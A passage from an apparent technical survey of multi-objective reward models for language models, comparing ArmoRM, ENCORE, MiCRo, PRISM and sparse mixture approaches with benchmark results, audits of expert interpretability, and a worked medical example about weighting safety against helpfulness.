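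Helpfulness appears twice among the nineteen objectives because Wang, Xiong and colleagues kept similar objectives separate when different judges had used different rubrics. About 200 US annotators rated HelpSteer, while GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback. Safety appears once, and its expert learns from yes-or-no labels on about 5% of the examples.

### Subtracting verbosity

Most of the experts gave higher scores to wordier answers. A weighted average of them would have the same bias, so the researchers subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each score:

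rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbosity

They chose each λᵢ so that rᵢ′ has zero correlation with the verbosity score on the UltraFeedback data. They used Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of values. With ordinary (Pearson) correlation, λᵢ would be the covariance of rᵢ and the verbosity score divided by the variance of the verbosity score.

The correction depends on how well the verbosity expert measures length. The expert predicts how wordy a HelpSteer annotator would find the answer, and HelpSteer had only one annotator per response. When Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected its successor, *HelpSteer2*, with at least three annotators per response, agreement on verbosity was initially 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Better guidelines and filtering raised it to 0.55.

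Zero correlation may also be slightly too strict a target. Human ratings of verbosity and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.26 in HelpSteer and 0.06 in HelpSteer2, so some of the extra length was probably useful. For the patient on blood thinners, the qualified answer, B, is the longest of the three, so a penalty on verbosity would probably lower its score the most.

Length bias has persisted despite this and other corrections. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models and still found problems with length, as well as with flattery and overconfidence.

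### A gate that reads only the prompt

The second stage adds the gate, a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. Its input is the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before the response begins. A softmax function turns its outputs into 19 weights gᵢ(x) that are never negative and sum to one. The final score is

R(x, y) = Σ gᵢ(x) · rᵢ′(x, y)

All responses to a prompt share the same weights, so the gate cannot increase the weight on safety for a particular dangerous response. It can only give safety a large weight in advance, on prompts that seem likely to produce dangerous responses.

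To train the gate, Wang, Xiong and colleagues kept everything else fixed and used ten datasets of preference pairs, with about a million pairs in total. The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with an extra scaling number, β:

−log σ(β · [R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)])

R is roughly a weighted average of scores between 0 and 1, so two responses rarely differ by more than one point. Without β to scale this difference, the predicted probability of a preference would rarely exceed 73%. β starts at 100 and changes during training. At that starting value, a difference of 0.02 gives a probability of 88%.

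The verbosity correction changes how to read the weights. Written out in full, the score is

R = Σ gᵢrᵢ − (Σ gᵢλᵢ) · r_verbosity

The coefficients on the original scores therefore don't sum to one, and the coefficient on verbosity can be negative. Each λᵢ is fixed, but the total penalty on verbosity varies with the prompt because the gate changes the weight on each λᵢ.

### RewardBench then and now

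Wang, Xiong and colleagues tested ArmoRM on RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark that measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The baseline in the table is the Bradley–Terry model that ArmoRM started from. For the column with fixed weights, they learned one set of weights for all prompts, a test they added in the published version of their paper.

| Category | Bradley–Terry baseline, 8B | ArmoRM, fixed weights | ArmoRM, gate | Nemotron-4 340B |
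|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 83.6 | 84.9 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| Chat | 99.4 | 99.4 | 96.9 | 95.8 |
| Chat Hard | 65.1 | 62.3 | 76.8 | 87.1 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 90.2 | 92.2 | 91.5 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 92.5 | 97.3 | 93.7 |
| Older test sets (half weight) | 74.9 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 67.4 |

ArmoRM nearly matched a model more than forty times its size. Most of its lead over the baseline came from the gate, since the 19 experts with fixed weights beat the baseline by only 1.3 points overall and did worse on Chat Hard. The gate raised Chat Hard by 14.5 points and Reasoning by 4.8. It lowered Chat by 2.5 points, or only about nine of some 350 pairs. These results are good evidence that different prompts need different weights, at least for predicting which response the benchmark labels as better.

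These scores are now out of date. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder successor, *RewardBench 2*, in which a reward model has to pick the best of four responses for most prompts, so random guessing scores 25%. ArmoRM scored 66.5%, compared with 77.2% for the leader at the time, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a judge.

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can detect subtle errors and avoid favoring a polished style, according to *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026). *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that ArmoRM averages 69.2% on RM-Bench and scores 55.8% on the hardest comparisons. The best model in the same comparison, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored 96.0% and 93.5%. Like ArmoRM, it has eight billion parameters, but it was trained on 40 million preference pairs and gives a single score, so high accuracy doesn't require a gate. The survey *Scaling Large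 Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists newer benchmarks, including one for long documents and one that tests whether a reward model follows a particular user's criteria.

Accuracy on safety items is weak evidence of whether a reward model makes reasonable trade-offs. Malik and colleagues deliberately kept their safety set conservative where users might disagree about what a model should do. Each item also contains one response that rightly declines and three that comply, so a reward model that always preferred declining would do very well. ArmoRM scored 82.2% on that set, but we can't infer from this how it would rank the three answers to the patient.

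### Where the weight on safety comes from

Wang, Xiong and colleagues wanted the gate to give safety a large weight for prompts that easily lead to unsafe answers and a small weight for mathematics prompts. The loss doesn't require this, because the gate learns whatever weights best predict the labels in the ten datasets. The paper doesn't report safety weights for any kind of prompt, so readers can't check whether the gate behaves as intended.

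To see what a small change in the weight does to the patient's question, suppose the gate chooses only between helpfulness and safety and ignores verbosity:

| Weight on safety | A, direct | B, qualified | C, referral only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | **0.557** | 0.526 | 0.543 |
| 0.51 | 0.543 | 0.525 | **0.557** |

Moving the safety weight from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the winner from A to C. The lead is only 0.014 points, so training on the raw scores would barely distinguish the two answers. But DPO discards the size of the lead, and GRPO does too when the group contains only these two answers.

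The labels determine on which side of 0.5 the weight falls. Suppose the training data contain many pairs like A against C, on prompts that the gate can't tell apart from this one, and a share q of the labels prefer C. The score gap is 1.4(w − 0.5), where w is the weight on safety. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability of preferring C equals q, which gives

w = 0.5 + ln[q/(1 − q)] / (1.4β)

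With β at 100, w is 0.49 if 20% of the labels prefer C and 0.51 if 80% do. The winner changes when q passes one half, whatever β is, so a gate trained this way follows the majority of labels on similar prompts.

The mix of datasets determines who takes part in that vote. If annotators prefer A in 60 pairs from a helpfulness dataset and C in 40 pairs from a harmlessness dataset, A wins. Doubling the harmlessness dataset makes the count 60 to 80, so C wins, even though no annotator has changed their mind.

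In ArmoRM's mix, UltraFeedback supplies about a third of the pairs and a Prometheus dataset about a fifth. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which contain the labels most directly about harm, together supply about 19%, though part of HH-RLHF concerns helpfulness. The paper lists the ten datasets and most of their sizes but doesn't discuss the resulting balance between safety and helpfulness. The weight on safety is therefore a by-product of which preference data were available in 2024 and how large each dataset was.

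The gate may also learn to recognise which dataset a prompt resembles, because annotators in different datasets followed different instructions. It would then work much like the domain classifiers of the last section, except that its weights would shift gradually between domains. A politely worded medical question might get a low safety weight because it resembles the helpfulness data, while a blunter version might get a higher one because it resembles the adversarial prompts.

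A developer could counteract all this, since the weights are available for every prompt. They could log the safety weight on a set of medical questions, or set a minimum safety weight of 0.6 for those questions and publish that minimum. This is an advantage over a single score, provided that the expert called "safety" measures safety.

### Testing the names

ArmoRM's model card, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, demonstrates the model on a prompt asking for synonyms of "beautiful". After the verbosity correction, the largest coefficient is 0.199 for code complexity, which should make readers cautious, since the prompt doesn't involve code. The next largest in magnitude are verbosity at −0.109 and UltraFeedback's instruction following at 0.079.

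The code complexity expert was trained only on ratings of code, so its score for a list of adjectives has no clear meaning, though it presumably reflects something that helps predict preferences on such prompts. The model card shows that the 19 terms add up to the final score, but this breakdown doesn't explain the score in terms a person would recognise.

An informal independent audit tested the names more systematically. The auditor scored both responses in 800 HH-RLHF pairs with all 19 experts and calculated the rank correlation between every two experts. Of the 171 correlations, 25 exceeded 0.7. The correlation was 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness, 0.86 between safety and honesty, and 0.71 between safety and helpfulness.

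The auditor also trained simple classifiers to predict from the model's internal state whether an expert's score was above its median. The classifiers were right 74% to 92% of the time, which the auditor took as a sign that each expert had learned something real. But each expert is a weighted sum of that internal state, so a linear classifier should do well even if the expert's name were meaningless.

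The validity tests asked whether an expert gave the preferred response a higher score. An expert passed if it did so for at least 65% of pairs, by a margin that was statistically reliable. The results depended heavily on the data:

- On HH-RLHF, one expert out of 19 passed. The helpfulness expert agreed with the labels 43% of the time and the safety expert 52%.
- On RewardBench, 17 passed, and the safety expert was right 85% of the time.
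- On HelpSteer2, 18 passed on pairs that differed in overall quality.

The auditor concludes that the experts work but that HH-RLHF mixes too many qualities to show it. This may be right, but the first two tests are weak evidence either way. The audit used the first 800 HH-RLHF pairs instead of a random sample, so harmlessness pairs could make up most of them. On such pairs, a good helpfulness expert should often disagree with the label. On RewardBench, 17 of the 19 experts predict the preferred response, including experts for unrelated qualities, most likely because all of them respond to general quality.

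In a more informative test, the auditor selected HelpSteer2 pairs in which one human rating differed by at least two points and the other four by at most one. The matching expert ranked the pair correctly 95% of the time for verbosity, 86% for complexity (with only 35 pairs), 67% for both helpfulness and coherence, and 64.5% for correctness. The verbosity expert clearly tracks verbosity, which supports the length correction. On the 200 helpfulness pairs, the expert labelled "safety" did slightly better than the helpfulness expert, at 71%, but that difference could easily be chance.

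This test covers only the five HelpSteer objectives, and it suits those experts unusually well because Wang, Dong and colleagues based HelpSteer2's guidelines on HelpSteer's. It does not test conflicts between safety and helpfulness.

Another problem is that the audit reports results for "engagement", "relevance", "depth" and "harmlessness", none of which is among the 19 names in the model card. The labels for the HelpSteer experts are probably correct, because those experts come first in the card's order and behaved as their names suggest. The other labels may be attached to the wrong experts, in which case the 0.86 reported for safety and honesty belongs to a different pair of experts.

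Nadaf (2026) supports the broader finding of overlap. Using *reward-lens*, a software library for examining the inside of reward models, he compared the internal directions that ArmoRM associates with helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. Their cosine similarities (0 for unrelated directions, 1 for identical ones) ranged from 0.34 to 0.95, so no two directions were opposed.

Nadaf also found that the parts of ArmoRM that appear to contribute most to a score are not the parts whose removal changes it most. The average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.03, although he tested only one response pair for each of three qualities. An auditor who wants to know what drives a score has to intervene in the model rather than read off the contributions.

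### What overlap does to a weight

Some of the overlap comes from the human ratings themselves. Helpfulness and correctness ratings correlated at 0.85 in HelpSteer and 0.94 in HelpSteer2, because a wrong answer is rarely helpful. A model that predicted both ratings perfectly would reproduce this correlation, so the correlation is not evidence of bad training.

Overlap still makes individual weights hard to interpret. If two experts' scores have the same standard deviation and a correlation of ρ, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation √(2 − 2ρ) times as large. This factor is 1.41 for uncorrelated experts and 0.35 at ρ = 0.94, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness. Moving a tenth of the total weight from helpfulness to correctness therefore changes the final score about a quarter as much as moving it between uncorrelated experts. Many different sets of weights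 fit the training pairs almost equally well, and which set the gate learns may depend on chance, such as its random initialization.

A low weight on safety also doesn't mean safety has little influence. Suppose the safety and honesty experts do have a correlation of 0.86 and the same spread, and the gate gives honesty a weight of 0.3 and safety none. A response that is one standard deviation safer than average will still score about 0.26 standard deviations higher, because it will usually be more honest too.

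Objectives that usually agree with safety are not good enough for the patient's question. Answer A may be honest about the drug and still dangerous, in which case weighting honesty would not protect the patient. Two gates with nearly the same benchmark accuracy could score the answers differently if one relied on the safety expert and the other on closely related objectives, and a developer who compared only their accuracy would not notice.

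Overlap can also hide the conflict. Lee and colleagues tested separate helpfulness and harmlessness models on HH-RLHF prompts and found that they ranked about three in four pairs of responses in opposite orders. ArmoRM's helpfulness and safety experts had a correlation of +0.71 on HH-RLHF responses, if the audit labelled those experts correctly. The comparison is rough because Lee and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt, while the audit pooled responses to different prompts. But experts that all draw on a model trained to predict overall preference will probably disagree less than separately trained ones, even when the values behind them conflict.

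### ENCORE: less weight for scattered ratings

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) object to gates because they need extra training data and because it is hard to see why a multi-layer network gave an expert its weight. Their alternative, *ENCORE*, uses a formula to compute weights for ten safety rules and applies the same weights to every prompt. They picked the rules, which include protecting privacy and avoiding discrimination, from a list of 100 with GPT-4's help. Llama 3 70B rated the responses in about 70,000 preference pairs on each rule, and they trained a smaller reward model to predict those ratings.

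The method rests on the entropy of each rule's ratings:

H = −Σ p(z) · ln p(z)

where p(z) is the share of responses that got rating z. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. Li, Chen and colleagues found that rules with higher entropy were worse at picking the response that people had preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on HH-RLHF and −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF, with ten rules in each case. They therefore set the weight of rule k to

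w_k = exp(−H_k/τ) / Σ exp(−H_j/τ)

The setting τ, normally 2, controls the strength of the penalty. At that value, a rule whose entropy is 1 higher than another's gets about 61% as much weight.

They also prove that if a rule doesn't rate preferred responses higher than rejected ones, training with the Bradley–Terry loss leaves its weight near zero. This is true of uninformative rules, but a high-entropy rule can be informative. For example, a rule whose ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 has the highest possible entropy on that scale, yet it could rank every pair correctly. The link between entropy and accuracy is an observation about these rules and this rating model, and it might not hold for others.

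On RewardBench's safety tasks, ENCORE beat both equal weights and a gate like ArmoRM's:

| Weighting of the ten rules | All safety tasks | Do Not Answer | Harmless prompts that look unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 85.5% | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Gate | 86.0% | 77.2% | 73.6% |
| ENCORE | 88.5% | 91.9% | 72.4% |

Nearly all of ENCORE's lead over the gate comes from Do Not Answer, a set of requests that a model should decline. ENCORE did slightly worse than the gate on harmless prompts that look unsafe, where the better response is to help. Its formula has no setting for caution, but it produced a somewhat more cautious reward model. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much missed refusals matter compared with unnecessary ones, and the overall average weights each task by its number of prompts.

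ENCORE gives less weight to rules with higher entropy, which measures how much one model's ratings vary across responses, not how much people disagree about the rule. Suppose one rule says a model should never discuss doses without a doctor. If the rating model gives 90% of responses the top score and spreads the rest evenly over four lower scores, the entropy is 0.46, even if half the population thinks the rule is wrong. A rule against incorrect doses might have evenly spread ratings and an entropy of 1.61 because answers range from accurate to dangerous, although nobody disputes the rule. ENCORE would give the disputed rule nearly 1.8 times the weight of the undisputed one.

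Even a direct measure of human disagreement would not by itself justify lower weights. In HelpSteer2, Wang, Dong and colleagues removed about 10% of their samples because annotators' helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. They acknowledged that such differences can reflect individual preferences as well as misunderstandings, so a filter that looks like quality control may also discard real preferences. The accuracy that ENCORE relies on has a similar weakness because it measures agreement with the recorded preference. A rule that matters a great deal to a minority will look inaccurate whenever the majority's choice becomes the label.

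A lower weight makes sense if each person rates a rule differently from one week to the next. If people are consistent but disagree with each other, lowering the weight decides the dispute in favour of those who care least about the rule.

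## MiCRo and sparse mixtures: learned experts that have no names

ArmoRM's experts learn from ratings of named qualities. Such ratings are expensive, and they limit the experts to the qualities rated. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) instead trains several experts on ordinary preference pairs. These experts have numbers instead of names, so people have to find out afterwards what each one measures. Two audits from 2026 tested how well this can be done.

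### One score for several groups

Shen and colleagues assume that the labels come from K groups of people, each with its own scores r_k. The probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = Σ P(group k | x) · σ(r_k(x, y₁) − r_k(x, y₂))

MiCRo proves that a single Bradley–Terry model has an irreducible error on preference data from groups that disagree, a part of the loss that remains however large the model is. This error grows as the groups' preferences move further apart and as the smallest group gets larger.

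In the example of the patient on blood thinners, if half of the annotators choose the direct answer (A) over the bare referral (C) 90% of the time, and the other half choose C 90% of the time, the best single prediction is a 50% chance of A, which gives an average loss of 0.69. A model given each annotator's group would have an average loss of 0.33.

But this gap comes from not knowing which group gave the label, so a mixture of these two groups also predicts 50% unless the prompt or some other context reveals the group.

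Mixtures have another advantage when there are three or more responses. If 60% of people rank A above B above C and the other 40% rank them in reverse, then 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer A to C. A mixture can match all three figures almost exactly. A single Bradley–Terry model that gives 60% for A over B and for B over C has to give 69% for A over C, because its score differences add up.

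### The mixture loss

MiCRo starts from an existing reward model with three billion parameters, which stays fixed. It adds K experts, each a single linear layer, and a small gate that turns the prompt into weights f_k(x). For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

−log Σ f_k(x) · σ(r_k(x, y⁺) − r_k(x, y⁻)) + 0.5 · Σ f_k(x) · log f_k(x)

The first term turns each expert's score difference into a probability and then averages them, whereas ArmoRM averages the scores first. Suppose two experts with equal weights have score differences of +6 and −1. Averaging the scores gives a difference of 2.5, or a 92% chance that people prefer the first response. Averaging the probabilities gives 63%, because no expert can add more than its own weight to the total.

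The loss also allows experts to keep opposite preferences. Under the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, an expert that gives the labelled response only a 2% chance of being preferred is corrected strongly. If a second expert with the same weight gives that response a 98% chance, the mixture loss corrects the first expert only about a fiftieth as strongly.

The second term is lowest when all the weights are equal. Shen and colleagues added it to stop one expert from taking over.

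Shen and colleagues tested the experts on Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), a synthetic dataset in which each pair of responses comes with two criteria that favour opposite responses. One of the ten experts agreed with the labels for clarity 100% of the time, for scientific rigour 95% and for linguistic creativity only 28%. For another expert, the figures were 28%, 21% and 95%. This is good evidence that plain preference labels can produce experts with opposed preferences. However, the data made this easier than usual, because the researchers had removed the training pairs on which all criteria agreed.

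### Adapting the router to context

The prompt often doesn't reveal what a user wants, so MiCRo has a second stage. Shen and colleagues add a sentence of context to each prompt, such as a request for clear and easy instructions, and retrain only the router. They use the Hedge algorithm, which shifts weight towards the experts that predict the labels best:

1. For each labelled pair, calculate the probability p_k that each expert gives to the preferred response.
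2. Multiply each expert's current weight by p_k^(1/τ), then rescale the weights to sum to one.
3. Train the router to produce these new weights for that prompt and context.

The temperature τ was 0.001 or 0.0001, which makes the targets close to hard routing. At 0.001, if two experts start with equal weights and give the preferred response probabilities of 0.60 and 0.59, the first gets about 20 million times the weight of the second. The router changes more gradually because it has to fit many such targets at once.

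With 50 examples for each criterion, or 450 in total, MiCRo reached 82.2% accuracy on RPR, compared with 65.9% for a single reward model. On HelpSteer2, MiCRo reached 78.3% and the single model 76.3%. The advantage on RPR shrank to 1.1 points (81.1% against 80.0%) when the experts came from Preference-700K, a large mix of public preference datasets.

Shen and colleagues warn that some experts may encode harmful preferences, since nobody specifies what they should learn.

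### PRISM: less influence for uncertain experts

Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, give each expert two outputs, an average score μ and a standard deviation s that represents its uncertainty. The probability that people prefer y⁺ is then approximately

σ([μ(y⁺) − μ(y⁻)] / √(1 + (π/8) · (s₊² + s₋²)))

where s₊ and s₋ are the standard deviations for the two responses. PRISM keeps them between 0.3 and 5. A two-point lead means a probability of 87% at the lowest uncertainty and 61% at the highest. High uncertainty also weakens the training signal for the average scores, so an expert learns less from pairs on which it is uncertain.

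Training has two stages. The experts first learn with equal weights, then stay fixed while a router learns to weight them from the prompt. In the second stage, the loss also compares one expert's score for the preferred response with another expert's score for the rejected one. This requires the experts' scores to share a zero point, which the first stage doesn't provide because it only compares scores from the same expert.

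PRISM was slightly more accurate than MiCRo, with 79.1% on HelpSteer2, 83.2% on RPR and 91.8% on RewardBench, where MiCRo scored 90.2%. When Zhou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train policies, win rates remained stable with PRISM but peaked early and then collapsed with an ordinary reward model.

Zhou and colleagues say that the average scores capture subjective preferences and the standard deviations capture a lack of knowledge. The average deviation was indeed 25% higher on unfamiliar data. But their derivation shows that training also raises an expert's uncertainty whenever a label contradicts its ranking, so PRISM can treat a disagreement about values as an error. If a safety expert ranks C above A but most annotators chose A, the expert's uncertainty on similar questions will rise and its influence will fall, even if it estimated the risk of bleeding perfectly.

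The researchers named the eight experts afterwards, based on the qualities each did well on. The names include "humor and entertainment" and "rigor and factuality", and two experts share a description about conciseness. None of the names concerns safety, which was not among the 14 qualities used to assign them.

### What anonymous labels cannot reveal

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that this problem goes beyond PRISM. They consider data in which anonymous annotators have to choose one of two responses. An even split between A and C could then mean any of the following:

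- Every annotator chooses at random.
- Half of the annotators consistently prefer A, and the other half consistently prefer C.
- Nobody has a preference, but the form requires a choice.

A developer should respond differently in each of the three cases, but Saravanan and colleagues prove that no method can distinguish them using such labels alone. Any groups a mixture finds in these data depend partly on its assumptions, for example that a linear layer can represent each group's preferences.

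Asking some annotators the same question twice shows how much of the disagreement is stable. Saravanan and colleagues measure this with τ (unrelated to the temperature above), which is twice the difference between how often two people disagree and how often one person changes their answer. In the example with two groups, two people disagree 50% of the time and one person changes their answer 18% of the time, so τ is 0.64. If everyone chose at random, both rates would be 50% and τ would be zero. Giving annotators a "no preference" option shows how many of them have no preference.

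The proof assumes that the two answers are independent, which is doubtful if people remember what they said before. The guarantee also requires about 15,000 repeated answers to classify one question with 95% confidence when τ is 0.1 away from the cut-off. In simulations, the only tests so far, 64 or fewer were enough.

### Uniform routing and similar experts

Wang, Mu and colleagues published the first of the two audits, *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, in June 2026. They varied the loss while keeping the underlying model and training data fixed. They used Stanford Human Preferences, a collection of Reddit questions and answers, and sorted it into academic, professional, cooking and fiction categories. They then trained mixtures of five experts without giving the experts the category labels.

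The measure of routing entropy is 1 when all experts get equal weight and 0 when one expert gets all of it. The purity measure counts how many of the 50 test questions on which an expert had the most weight came from that expert's main category.

| Measure | Conventional mixture | MiCRo | Sparse mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 72.6% | 70.2% |
| Routing entropy | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.157 |
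| Correlation between experts | 0.594 | 0.525 | 0.010 |
| Expert purity | 60.8% | 50.3% | 84.8% |
| Expert's lead over the average expert in its category (points) | −0.4 | 0.2 | 5.6 |

The conventional mixture gave its experts nearly equal weights on every question, and the experts were similar to each other, so there is little point in interpreting them individually. MiCRo's routing was even more uniform, as expected from a loss that rewards equal weights. Its purity was not much better than chance, since 41% of the test questions were academic.

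The sparse mixture in the last column has the same architecture but adds three penalties to the loss:

- Local sparsity penalises high routing entropy on each prompt, so that only a few experts get most of the weight.
- Global balance penalises low entropy in the weights averaged over a batch, so that the router doesn't send every prompt to the same expert.
- Expert diversity penalises the squared correlation between the experts' score differences, so that they don't all rank responses the same way.

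An entropy of 0.157 is about what we would get if one expert had 95% of the weight and the other four shared the rest. The sparse mixture's accuracy was 2.7 points below the conventional mixture's and slightly below the single reward model's 70.7%, so on this dataset the penalties removed all of the mixture's gain in accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also tried different penalty strengths, with one training run each. Without the diversity penalty, routing entropy was low, at 0.087, but the experts' correlation was 0.782 and their purity was 43.2%. The router strongly favored some experts over others even though they were nearly identical, and an auditor who looked only at the router's weights would miss this. With the diversity penalty, purity rose to 85.6%, but it fell to 54.8% when the researchers doubled the other two penalties, so a developer can't rely on the method without checking the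 result.

Even in the sparse mixture, an expert's category doesn't reliably show which questions it is best on. In one run the researchers examined in detail, the "fiction" expert was the most accurate of the five on fiction, academic and professional questions. It got only 24% of the weight on academic questions, and the mixture's accuracy on these was seven points lower than a single reward model's.

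### Changing the weights by hand

An expert might match a category only because the router sorts prompts well. To test whether the experts themselves differ, Wang and colleagues changed the routing weights and looked at how the rankings changed.

They trained mixtures of ten experts on RPR with the criterion written into each prompt, then tested them with the criterion removed. For each criterion, they picked the expert that the router had most clearly associated with it. They set that expert's weight to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% in turn and scaled the others down. Then they counted the pairs that the mixture got wrong without this expert but now got right.

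With all the weight on the chosen expert, the sparse mixture corrected more than 60% of these errors. Averaged over the four weights, it corrected 4.2 percentage points more than the next best model and introduced few new errors.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the weight themselves. However, giving more weight to a randomly chosen expert also changed many rankings, so part of the effect comes from the experts differing from each other, whether or not their labels are right. None of the 17 criteria in the test concerned safety.

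### An expert for harmful requests

Wang and colleagues then trained a sparse mixture of 20 experts on Preference-700K, which has no fixed set of categories. For each expert, a language model read the 20 prompts on which that expert had the most weight and described what they had in common. A second language model judged which other prompts fitted the description, and the researchers measured how well these judgements correlated with the routing weights. They also compared each expert's accuracy with the average expert's on the 10% of prompts where that particular expert had the most weight.

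| Expert | Prompts, as described | Correlation with description | Lead over average expert (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Competitive mathematics | 0.42 | 32.00 |
| 14 | Legal or procedural advice | 0.33 | 24.32 |
| 5 | Harmful, illegal or policy-violating content | 0.43 | 7.97 |
| 4 | Personal advice or recommendations | 0.50 | 6.80 |
| 18 | Illegal, harmful or unethical activities | 0.36 | 6.76 |
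| 13 | Illegal, harmful or sexually explicit activities | 0.62 | 3.35 |

On average, the experts led by 15.1 points, compared with 0.1 in a conventional mixture. Accuracy was only one point lower, at 83.8%.

A clear description of an expert does not show that it judges responses better than the other experts do. The router sends harmful requests to Expert 13, whose description fits its routing weights as well as any in the model. But Expert 13 judges the responses to those requests barely better than its peers, and its lead is the smallest of the 20. An auditor who read only the descriptions might mistake it for a safety specialist.

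The small lead could mean that all 20 experts handle these requests well, or that none does. It is also unclear from the description whether expert 13 scores refusals or compliance higher. And the router may not send the patient's question to expert 13, because it could just as easily classify the question as personal advice.

### Fifty examples

The experts' differences pay off when someone wants to adapt the model. Wang and colleagues took mixtures trained on Preference-700K and updated only their routers with Hedge, using 50 examples of one RPR criterion at a time. They averaged the results over seven criteria:

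| Model | Before | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse mixture | 46.3% | 72.1% | 25.8 |
| Conventional mixture | 43.9% | 53.5% | 9.6 |
| MiCRo | 43.9% | 53.3% | 9.4 |
| ArmoRM | 42.2% | 42.9% | 0.6 |

All four models started below 50% accuracy because many of the criteria, such as humour and creativity, often favour responses that the models had learned to rank lower. Five examples raised the sparse mixture's accuracy by about 14 points.

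ArmoRM probably gains so little because its experts overlap. If every expert ranks A above C, no set of non-negative weights can put C first, so an adapted router needs experts that disagree. ArmoRM can follow criteria stated in the prompt, and had scored 84.0% on RPR when Shen and colleagues tested it that way.

The sparse mixture's lead depends on the training data. When Wang and colleagues trained on LMArena, a collection of users' votes between chatbots, the adapted sparse and conventional mixtures scored 79.2% and 78.7%, respectively, and a simple ensemble of 20 reward models scored 80.0%. When they trained on Preference-700K with a larger underlying model, the sparse mixture scored 80.2% and the conventional one 65.9%.

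Easy adaptation also makes it easy to weaken safety. Wang and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that a model adapted to one person's preferences could bypass fairness and safety constraints and reinforce harmful behaviour or addictive use. Someone who chose the most direct answer in 50 comparisons about cooking and travel might shift the router towards experts that also favour A in the patient's case. The model has no safety setting, so this could happen without anyone deliberately lowering one. A developer could guard against this by running a fixed set of medical questions before and after each adaptation and rejecting any router that changes the preferred answer.

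### From routing weights to contributions

As in ArmoRM, the weights depend only on the prompt. They show which prompts an expert receives, but they can't explain why the model scores A above C. In August, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, proposed a measure that combines the weight with the expert's scores. They call it contribution contrast:

contrast of expert k = f_k(x) · [r_k(x, y⁺) − r_k(x, y⁻)]

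Suppose one expert has a weight of 0.9 and scores the preferred response 0.1 points higher than the rejected one, while another has a weight of 0.1 and scores it 2 points lower. Their weighted score differences are +0.09 and −0.2, which sum to −0.11, so the lower-weight expert determines the ranking and the model places the rejected response first.

Wang and colleagues describe an expert by taking the ten response pairs for which its contrast is largest, positive or negative, and having a language model summarise what distinguishes the responses. They also apply the three penalties to the contrasts instead of the routing weights during training.

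The resulting descriptions are more useful for the patient's question. On Reddit data, according to a description based on routing weights, an expert receives requests for practical advice, "often legal or medical". According to one based on contrasts, an expert favours "blunt, decisive guidance rather than hedged or meandering replies". That expert would probably prefer A to B. In the model trained on Preference-700K, one expert favours "detailed, structured explanations rather than refusals or deflections", which would count against C. None of the 20 descriptions for that model mentions safety or caution.

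Wang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing pairs to represent an expert, all on the same model and the same Reddit data. For each set of pairs, they measured how often the expert and the full model preferred the same response, and how often removing the expert changed the result:

| Pairs chosen by | Expert agrees with full model | Removal changes the result | Expert's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
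| Routing weight | 77.9% | 8.3% | 64.2% |
| Score difference | 85.6% | 7.5% | 64.9% |
| Contribution contrast | 93.4% | 7.9% | 78.9% |

The agreement in the last row is high partly because the model's overall score difference is the sum of the experts' contrasts, so when one contrast is very large, the sum usually has the same sign. Agreement can also be high because the experts are all alike. When Wang and colleagues trained a model without any penalties, its experts agreed with the full model 99.8% of the time, but removing one changed only 0.02% of the results.

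Removing an expert is therefore the more demanding test, and contribution contrast did no better than routing weights on it. Even among pairs chosen to show an expert's influence, the result was the same without that expert in about 92% of cases. On Preference-700K, removal changed only 1.3% of results. As Nadaf found for ArmoRM, a large contribution doesn't show that the result depended on it.

Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can't guarantee that an expert represents one clear preference and may miss patterns that are rare in the training data. Nobody knows the true structure of people's preferences, so the measures can show only that a description is consistent with the model's behaviour. The researchers add that the learned patterns are not evidence of desirable or widely shared values.

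### Auditing the patient's question

An auditor with access to the experts' weights and scores could combine these methods. The figures below are invented and compare A with C:

| Expert, described by its prompts | Weight | Score for A minus score for C | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.07 |
| General information | 0.2 | +1.5 | +0.30 |
| Harmful requests | 0.1 | −2.0 | −0.20 |

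A wins by 0.17 points. A still wins if the auditor removes the personal advice expert and rescales the other weights, even though the routing weights suggest that this expert determined the result. If the auditor removes the general information expert instead, C wins. C also wins if the weight of the harmful requests expert rises from 10% to just over 17%.

Without trusting any of the names, the auditor can repeat the test with reworded questions, look for small changes in the weights that reverse the result, and check every adapted router the same way.

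But the auditor can't learn from the router whether 10% is the right weight for the expert that favours caution. As with ArmoRM's gate, training set that weight to predict the labels, and anonymous forced choices don't show whether the preference for A is stable or whether people had one at all. To find out, the developer would have to ask some of the annotators the same question again and let them say that they have no preference.

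## LASeR and BayesianRouter: picking one reward model at a time

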